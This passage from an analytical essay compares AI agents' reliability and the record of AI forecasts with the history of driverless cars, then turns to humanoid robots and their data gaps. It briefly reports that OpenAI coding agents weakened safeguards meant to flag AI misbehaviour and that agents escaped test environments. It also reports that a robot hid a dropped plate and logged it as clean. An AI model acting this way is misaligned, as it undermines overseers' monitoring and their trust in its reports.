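METR estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's driver assistance doubles every 20 months, while the recent doubling time for software is four months. A reliability gap that would take ten years to close at the driving pace would therefore take two at the software pace. Beyond 99%, each extra nine needs another 3.3 doublings, which fits Karpathy's "march of nines", his claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. This claim is compatible with reliable agents arriving soon, as long as the four-month doubling time also holds at higher success rates.

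### Where the data depart from Ord's model

Real agents are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 5.5, close to the factor of about five that Kwa, West and colleagues found. Ord's formula gives a ratio of 3.1, which would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

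The difference grows at higher success rates. For GPT-5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while METR's S-shaped curve, fitted to the same two horizons, gives about 30 seconds. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon would have to double 8.1 times to reach the current 50% horizon. That would take 2.7 years if it doubled every four months, or 13.6 years if it doubled every 20 months.

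Success rates on tasks of the same length also vary much more than the model predicts. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed in all six at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64.

This variation helps employers who can identify the tasks an agent always completes. They can use the agent for those tasks and keep people on the others, just as a robotaxi company starts with streets its cars can handle. However, six successes are weak evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of 61% would succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds 99% takes about 300 consecutive successes. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for cars uses the same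 reasoning, but a company can run 300 automatically graded tasks far more easily than it can drive 275 million miles.

Both estimates of the 99% horizon are doubtful for another reason. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Shortening a task from 25 minutes to 2 may therefore barely improve an agent's reliability. The few failures on short tasks could have causes unrelated to length, such as a misunderstood instruction.

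### What agents did at work in 2026

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show how agents perform on tasks that nobody designed as a test. The first two rows of the table come from EconoTimes. The last two are rough estimates from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the first two, taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
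| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon barely grew. If these results are right, METR's expectation that horizons grow at similar rates at every success rate doesn't hold for this work, and the waits in the earlier table are too short. Self-driving cars likewise became impressive on typical roads well before they became dependable.

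The estimates rest on only two figures for each month, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range those figures cover. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave agents. If they delegated harder work as the agents improved, that would hide some of the progress. Some tasks may also have been impossible as described, and better AI could not complete those.

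In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with more data. He argues that 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's results suggest, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected. He estimates that, for the same models, METR's method would give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. But the ratios are uncertain because he had to convert scores from another index of AI ability into METR's units.

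A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every four months, agents would close the gap in 20 months, so forecasts based on even a very misleading test would be only slightly too early. Naam's claim that growth is slow therefore matters more for forecasts than his claim about the size of the gap.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. That code is close to what Karpathy meant by production software.

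So far, Karpathy's forecast looks wrong about interns but right about employees. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI sells agents and did the measuring itself, but the 35% success rate it reported on tasks of four to eight hours is compatible with a useful intern working under supervision.

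Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a stricter test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. In 2025 Karpathy had used both an employee and an intern as standards for agents, so whether these models fall short of his standard depends on which one he would insist on. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December.

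### Which kinds of work resemble driving?

The delays seen with self-driving cars should recur in tasks where errors have serious consequences, nobody can check the work in time, and the damage is permanent. The table shows how some examples rate on these three conditions. The ratings are judgments and assume that a company wants the AI to work without supervision.

| Work | Cost of an error | Checking before it does harm | Undoing it | Likely to follow driving? |
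|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report for an editor | Low | Easy for an editor who knows the subject | Easy | No |
| Making a program run faster | Low | Easy, by running and timing it | Easy | No |
| Updating a shop's website | Moderate | Partly, with tests and a trial on a few customers | Usually possible | Only slightly |
| Sending large payments | High | Easy if a person approves each one | Often impossible | Yes, once nobody approves them |
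| Writing a bank's security code | Very high | Hard, since a flaw can stay hidden for years | Impossible for leaked data | Yes |
| Answering emergency calls | Very high | No time | Impossible | Yes |
| Choosing a research direction | High, mostly in lost time | Hard, since results take months | Partly possible | Slow for other reasons |

Checking an agent's work matters most, because an error caught in time only wastes effort. A payment agent that is right 95% of the time can prepare transfers for a clerk today, but almost nobody would let it send them alone. Employers can also make work less like driving by testing changes on copies of the data, keeping backups, limiting what an agent can access and releasing changes to a few customers first. Software companies already take many of these precautions because human programmers make mistakes too. But agents write code much faster than people,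 so reviewers may become the bottleneck or start approving work they haven't read properly.

An agent can also cause harm that doesn't appear in the code it delivers, so a reviewer who checks only that code could miss it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. California sued the company the next month over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. Cruise faced a similar response when it lost its permission to operate driverless cars after one serious crash.

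Choosing a research direction could be slow to automate because mistakes are common but hard to identify. It can take months to recognise one, and experts may still disagree about it. Reinforcement learning works poorly without a clear measure of success, and better reliability on checkable tasks would not solve that problem. Carmakers faced a largely different problem, because crashes are obvious but the worst failures were too rare to learn from quickly. The delay in driverless cars therefore does not indicate how long the difficulty with research directions will last.

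## Does the lesson apply to robots?

The lesson applies strongly to a robot that works unsupervised in people's homes, and only weakly to one that repeats a single task behind a factory fence. Homes, like roads, produce many different rare situations, and housework requires more difficult movements than driving. But most of a robot's mistakes do less damage than a car's, so robots can start useful work at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in traffic.

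### How the two problems differ

| | Driverless car | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Steering, engine and brake | About 80 joints in a humanoid, by Brooks's count |
| Contact | Avoids touching anything but the road | Has to grip, push and bend things |
| Data at the start | People already drive cars that can record | Few robots do varied work yet |
| Energy in an accident | About 160,000 joules | About 600 joules |
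| Stopping when unsure | Stays upright, but may block traffic | An arm can hold still, but a walking robot without power falls |

The energy figures are for a 1,800-kilogram car at 30 miles per hour and a 70-kilogram robot that topples over. They leave out other ways a robot can do harm, such as spilling boiling water.

The number of joints matters less than it seems, because neural networks can control many joints at once. *Helix*, an article about the humanoid robot maker Figure's software, describes a network that controls 35 separate movements of the upper body 200 times a second.

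A bigger difference is that robots have to make contact with objects. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simulators work well for teaching robots to run or do backflips, but they can't reproduce friction and tiny deformations accurately enough to teach robots to handle objects. Robot makers therefore get less help from simulation than carmakers do.

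### Predictions and deployments

Robot makers, analysts and researchers have all given dates. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports what Musk told investors about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, and forecasts from the research firms Gartner and IDC. Musk's latest date is in *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes). *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (China Daily, 2026) reports forecasts by executives of the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the start-up 1X is taking orders for a home robot. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave a date in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Patel. Goldberg gave his view in *Why humanoid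 robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025).

| Speaker | Date said | Claim | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | March 2025 | Robot hands in real use stay "pathetic" compared with human ones | Beyond 2036 | Brooks |
| Levine | September 2025 | A robot can run a household by itself | About 2030 (median) | Patel |
| Goldberg | September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers | For at least ten years | The Robot Report |
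| Gartner | January 2026 | Fewer than 20 companies use humanoids in production in factories and supply chains | Through 2028 | Sellers |
| AgiBot | July 2026 | The industry moves to large-scale commercial use | End of 2026 | China Daily |
| 1X | By October 2026 | First US deliveries of its $20,000 home robot | End of 2026 | Salvador |
| IDC | 2026 | More than 750,000 humanoids shipped a year | 2030 | Sellers |
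| Musk | October 2026 | Tesla starts selling Optimus to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Sellers |
| Musk | December 2026 | Tesla makes Optimus on a large scale | Around the last quarter of 2027 | EconoTimes |

Some of these forecasts are about production or shipments, which can grow long before robots do much work. By IDC's count, manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, which left roughly 7,500 for real work. The world's factories had five million industrial robots of other kinds in 2025. Humanoid shipments are still rising quickly. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites another firm's estimate of 16,500 in the third quarter alone, or about 1,300 a week. Tesla hopes eventually to make 20,000 a week.

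Humanoid robots at work mostly do one job in one controlled area. Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) in a warehouse in Georgia. At Schaeffler's factories, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98% accuracy, which implies about 500 failures. Figure's robots placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for them. These robots have gone beyond demonstrations, but they are a long way from wide use.

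### Brooks on hands and falls

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to train robots on video of people using their hands, but video doesn't record touch or force. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and no robot hand has close to that many.

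Supporters of video training point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all improved enormously once networks learned from huge datasets. Brooks replies that engineers first converted the raw signals into a suitable form, using methods developed over decades to record and transmit sound, pictures and text. Nobody has a comparable method for recording touch and playing it back.

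Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most projects train a policy, which maps what the sensors detect now to the next movement. People seem instead to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost that sense. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a machine could learn to rely on other signals from the start. Brooks accepted that other sensors might work and said he objected to relying on ordinary cameras alone. Figure has since added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. This suggests he was right that ordinary cameras alone aren't enough, but it also removes part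 of his objection.

Some robots now plan as well. In a 2026 interview with The Peterman Post (*Sergey Levine*), Levine described a model that generates a picture of the next stage of a task and then works out the movements. He said it got one type of robot arm to fold a T-shirt without any examples of that arm folding one.

Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids balance by driving their legs with powerful motors, and if they fall anyway, the legs can hit someone hard. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight, so Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. The energy of a fall grows 16-fold, because the robot also falls from twice the height.

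A commenter who apparently works for Agility answered that companies can keep robots and people apart, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that is safe outside its enclosure. Brooks told the commenter not to expect one that soon. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for customers and investors. A wheeled base would solve the problem of falling but not the problem with hands.

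### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg compares the data behind language models with the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model of text and images. He took this figure from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Round numbers give a similar result. With 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), three-quarters of a word per token and 200 words a minute without a break, the reading time is

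15,000,000,000,000 × 0.75 / 200 ≈ 56 billion minutes ≈ 107,000 years

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. Many robots and their human operators had collected it in under a year. He wrote that at that rate, a general-purpose robot would be available in 100,000 years.

Data collection has become much faster. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the start-up was adding 10,000 hours of data a week in November 2025. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure's dataset of human behaviour was growing by about 35 minutes every second in September 2026. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practise tasks. The table shows how long each data source would take to provide 100,000 years' worth at a constant pace.

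| Source | What it records | Years of data per calendar year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's largest dataset | Robots steered by people | About 1 | 100,000 years |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting packages | 5.5 | 18,000 years |
| Generalist | Mostly people wearing recording devices | 59 | 1,700 years |
| Figure | People's behaviour | 2,100 | 48 years |
| Tesla's plan | 20,000 robots, if they never stopped | 20,000 | 5 years |

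Some of these years of data are more useful than others. Goldberg counts only video combined with a robot's motor commands, so recordings of people wouldn't qualify. Data from varied tasks is also more useful. Ambi, which Goldberg co-founded, has 22 years of robot data, but all of it comes from handling packages. Levine makes the same point about a car-welding robot arm, which could record a million welds a month and learn only to weld.

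Goldberg's estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as language models, and that an hour of movement teaches as much as an hour of reading. Nobody has established either assumption. Goldberg suspects that robots need more data, because physical skills are more complex. But they may need less new data if they can start from what a model has already learned from text, images or recordings of people. Generalist reports that its GEN-1.5 model, after extensive general training, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

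The data gap is therefore a good reason not to expect a robot butler in 2027, but a poor basis for predicting when one will arrive, because datasets can grow quickly. Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours to 500,000 in five months. If it kept growing by the same percentage every five months, it would reach 100,000 years, the size of the gap, in about 2031, though this projection uses only two data points.

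### Levine's case for an earlier start

Patel asked Levine why robots wouldn't repeat the history of cars, with a good demonstration followed by a decade of waiting. Levine first pointed out that machine perception is far better than it was in 2009, when Google began its car project. Language models also provide some common sense, such as knowing what a "slippery floor" sign means.

Levine's main argument is that many of a robot's mistakes are harmless and correctable. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised, but not learn to drive alone. A robot that folds a shirt badly can try again and learn from the attempt. Companies can therefore start with a narrow job, collect data while the robot works and gradually expand what it does, a process Levine calls a flywheel. In 2025 he hoped that a robot doing something people really wanted would be in use within one or two years.

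A robot can correct only the mistakes it notices. In one of Physical Intelligence's experiments, a robot that was washing plates dropped one on the floor, moved so that the plate was out of view, and recorded it as clean. In another, a robot that couldn't open a drawer put kitchen utensils in the oven, where a person might not notice them until after turning it on.

Cars could also gather data before driverless service began. By 2016, Tesla's customers had driven hundreds of millions of miles in cars that had its sensors and that they had paid for themselves. According to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Musk complained in October 2026 that Optimus has no such fleet. Robots can work without close supervision earlier in their development than cars could, but cars had a large supply of data earlier.

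Levine is no less optimistic than before, but he says reliability is the most likely reason for a delay. People could use early chatbots by rephrasing a question until the answer was good enough, but a robot that needs this much attention saves little work. He considers getting from 95% success to nearly 100% an unsolved problem. In one test, his company's robot made espresso for 13 hours, but a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes, including when to clean up.

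### What the scaling results measure

Published results from 2025 and 2026 show that more data improves robots. Some measure average error, while others count completed tasks.

| Result | Measure | Range tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, November 2025 | Error in predicting the next movement | Up to 270,000 hours of data, 16 sets of tasks | Error fell as data grew |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Success on three tasks | No general training, GEN-0 and GEN-1 | 19%, 64% and 99% |
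| Helix 2.5, September 2026 | Success at whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes | Without and with training on human behaviour | 9% and 56% |

For GEN-0, Generalist fitted the error L after training on D examples to

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. This is a scaling law for average error. Unlike the formula for Waymo's models, it has no floor, so it predicts that enough data would bring the error close to zero. The measurements can't confirm that. Generalist also found that its one-billion-parameter model soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve. On real robots, more general training raised the success rate, which reached 99% in certain cases.

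GEN-1's results are closer to what a customer cares about. The tasks behind its averages were servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, and each needed only about an hour of robot data. But Generalist changed its training methods as well as the amount of data, so the jump from 64% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of data alone. GEN-1 did not reach 99% on other tasks that Generalist tried. In its longest published run, it packed more than 1,800 blocks without human help. If Generalist had not picked that run out from others, it would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 600.

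Figure's test was the hardest because the homes and objects were new to the robots. They had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, tasks they had practised elsewhere. A trial failed if any part was incomplete or a person had to step in for safety. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report that also mentions that they improved predictably with more training data.

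The rise from 9% to 56% looks larger than the gain in reliability. Tidying the room meant putting away 13 to 15 toys. If that task had the average success rate and every toy were equally difficult, 9% would mean about 84% success per toy, and 56% would mean about 96%. The failure rate per toy would have fallen about fourfold, less than the tenfold drop that adds one nine of reliability. Success at these tasks is also weak evidence against Brooks's argument, since he accepts that robots can fold towels without a sense of touch or much precision.

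In academic work on a different kind of scaling, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one controller on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies with two, four or six legs, then used it on real robots without further training. This supports the hope that robots can share what they learn, but it provides little evidence about skilled hands because the study concerned legged bodies.

In 2026, Levine still thought robotics had not reached a stage of predictable scaling. The prediction errors of Generalist's models do follow a regular curve, but nobody has published a curve showing how much data a robot needs to go from 99% to 99.999% success at real tasks. A forecaster would need that curve to predict when homes will have reliable robots.

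### How reliable must a home robot be?

Suppose a home robot performs 1,000 actions a day, such as picking up a cup or closing a drawer, and its owner accepts one serious failure a year. It performs 365,000 actions a year, so the chance of a serious failure must be at most

1 / 365,000 ≈ 0.0000027 per action

If every failure were serious, the robot would need to succeed 99.9997% of the time. Starting from 99%, it would have to cut its failure rate 3,650-fold, or double its reliability almost 12 times. That would take about 20 years at the pace METR estimated for Tesla's driver assistance, or four years if reliability doubled every four months.

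But dropping a sock isn't serious. The requirement depends heavily on what share of failures do real harm.

| Share of failures that are serious | Success needed per action | Failures of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.9997% | 1 a year |
| 1 in 100 | 99.97% | 2 a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 3 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.3% | 27 a day |

This supports Levine's argument. A robot that only picks up toys might be acceptable in the third row, while one that cooks or lifts an elderly person belongs much nearer the first. Designers can also make failures less serious by limiting the robot's strength and keeping it away from the stove. But a robot in the last row, though safe enough, would still be too annoying to keep unless it fixed most of its own mistakes.

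A limit of one serious failure per home per year is also lenient. A million robots that just met it would have about 2,700 serious failures a day, and regulators would probably demand much better. Robots would at least be easier to test than cars. About 1.1 million actions without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence that a robot met the limit, and 1,000 robots could perform that many in a little over a day. But the test would have to cover a realistic variety of homes, and deaths would be rarer, so measuring their rate would take far longer.

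### Factories, warehouses and homes

In a factory, engineers can remove most of the long tail of rare situations by fixing the position of parts and keeping people out, so robots can be useful there long before they can handle a home. The main delays in factories will probably come from hardware, which was a smaller problem for driverless cars because carmakers already knew how to build durable vehicles. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk blames hands, durability and AI for the wait for Optimus. Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now, so factories and warehouses could automate quickly even if humanoids arrive late.

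Warehouse robots will probably expand gradually with human help, as robotaxis did. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Levine warns that companies can't avoid the remaining odd cases by making the surroundings slightly more orderly. Engineers proposed doing this for cars in the 1990s by putting magnetic sensors along highways, but the sensors couldn't deal with a person who stepped into the road.

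Home robots should face most of the same problems as self-driving cars. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls performing even simple tasks in new places the biggest challenge in robotics, and every home is different. Buyers of 1X's robot can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. The company also offers the robot for $499 a month. If remote staff cost $20 an hour, 50 minutes of help a day would use up the entire fee. The first delivery to a customer's home will therefore be weak evidence of when home robots will become common. Waymo's first public rides near Phoenix came almost six years before it had an open service in ten cities.

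## How have AI forecasts made since then fared?

In recent years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, the opposite of the carmakers' mistake. But several company leaders have named dates that were too early, and AI's effect on the wider economy is still small.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He scored AI researchers, company leaders, the general public, himself and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six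 to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
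| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes only as long as going from 2% to 4%.

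Todd had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Half of his measures are tests or maths problems, and Naam thinks METR's 80% horizons are far too long for real work (see the section on software agents). Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers are paying for something they can use.

### Larger forecasting studies

A 2022 tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests and in a mathematics contest, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

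| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the machines removed about 10,000. These forecasts, like those about robotaxis, could come true only if companies built expensive equipment and ran it cheaply.

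Across all 38 questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Even the group's median forecast did not clearly beat that rule. This counts against distrusting extrapolation in general, although the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

People who already expected rapid progress made better forecasts about tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (forecasting 62% against an actual 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% against 81%). But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue,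 about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

An older analysis of a forecasting tournament by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar split. Forecasters expected too little progress on AI tests and somewhat too much on economic indicators.

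### Deadlines that passed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks journalists are repeating the mistake they made with driverless cars, printing company leaders' forecasts without checking the leaders' track records. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and got no reply. Between those two forecasts, Musk named 2026 as a possible date for AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

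Musk pushed his date back by two years in 28 months, while AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. His postponements are therefore good evidence about his reliability but little evidence of how fast AI is improving.

Other well-known forecasts failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and judged only one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. Besides Musk's, the misses were:

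- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Karpathy's ten-year estimate for agents was far more cautious.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The site picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate has the same bias as Brooks's list of car executives.

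Hinton's forecast was largely right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about radiologists' jobs. AI can now read X-rays and other scans, but the economist Ilian Mihov says hospitals want more radiologists than before because each one can handle many more images (reported in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*).

Marcus and Todd also disagree about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances very quickly. When one of its authors moved the expected date back, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* called the scenario a work of fiction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the scenario's authors, estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as they wrote. At that pace, something they placed two years away would take 27 to 34 months. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made. Marcus has also been wrong.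 He dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that anticipated the breakthroughs in mathematics.

### Brooks on methods that stop working

Past accuracy can't guarantee that a trend will continue. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, illustrates this with the history of steam power. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, then drove factories, trains and ocean-going ships, and from 1884 turned turbines to make electricity. Around 1900, steam lost out to other ways of powering cars, and it never suited aeroplanes. Brooks expects neural networks and reinforcement learning to reach a similar limit eventually, and says nobody knows when.

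The steam example supports caution about the distant future more than about the next few years. For almost 190 years, people kept finding major new uses for steam. Someone who predicted at a random moment in that period that this would end within ten years would have had about a 5% chance of being right. Waymo's disengagement trend is a better example for Brooks, because it broke almost as soon as there were enough data to fit it.

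If today's methods stall before they can automate most work, and Brooks is right about how slowly new technologies mature, replacing them could take a long time. A forecaster who takes this seriously could still give early dates a substantial probability, but would also give some probability to very late ones.

### How mathematics changed minds

Todd's worst miss was in mathematics. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. These are famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026.

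The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, were also surprised. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve such a problem or help substantially. They gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. AI did so about a year after the survey.

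Results like this led Patel to revise his forecast. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument depends on AI research resembling mathematics. In both, AI can persistently try ideas from many fields and find out which ones work. Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He also thinks AI companies need it less than mathematicians do, because the companies mainly want training methods that work rather than theory for its own sake.

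AI's success in mathematics could plausibly extend to AI research where experiments have a clear measure of success. The case for extending it to every field is much weaker, because a proof is easier to check than a business plan or a medical treatment. Patel partly agrees. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. He expects automated AI researchers to develop those abilities.

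In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about what happens if AI improves AI research while the supply of computing and data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks better software alone would probably set off a rapid chain of improvements within about three years, and Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance. Even so, Erdil and others now forecast much earlier dates than they used to.

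| Person | Earlier estimate | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | 60% chance of AGI by 2040 (July 2025) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | AGI in 30 years (2025) | Full automation by 2040 (median) |
| Christiano | 30% chance of AI with the economic impact of cheap simulated experts by July 2033 (July 2023) | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down |

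The earlier figures for Patel and Erdil come from the Limitless Podcast and the title of an interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports Christiano's new figure in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The definitions differ, so the size of each change is only approximate. A change of mind also doesn't show that the new date is right. Musk's dates for driverless cars also moved closer while the cars remained far from ready.

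### The economic effect so far

Forecasts about the economy look very different from forecasts about tests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to GDP. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, the total is about 0.6%.

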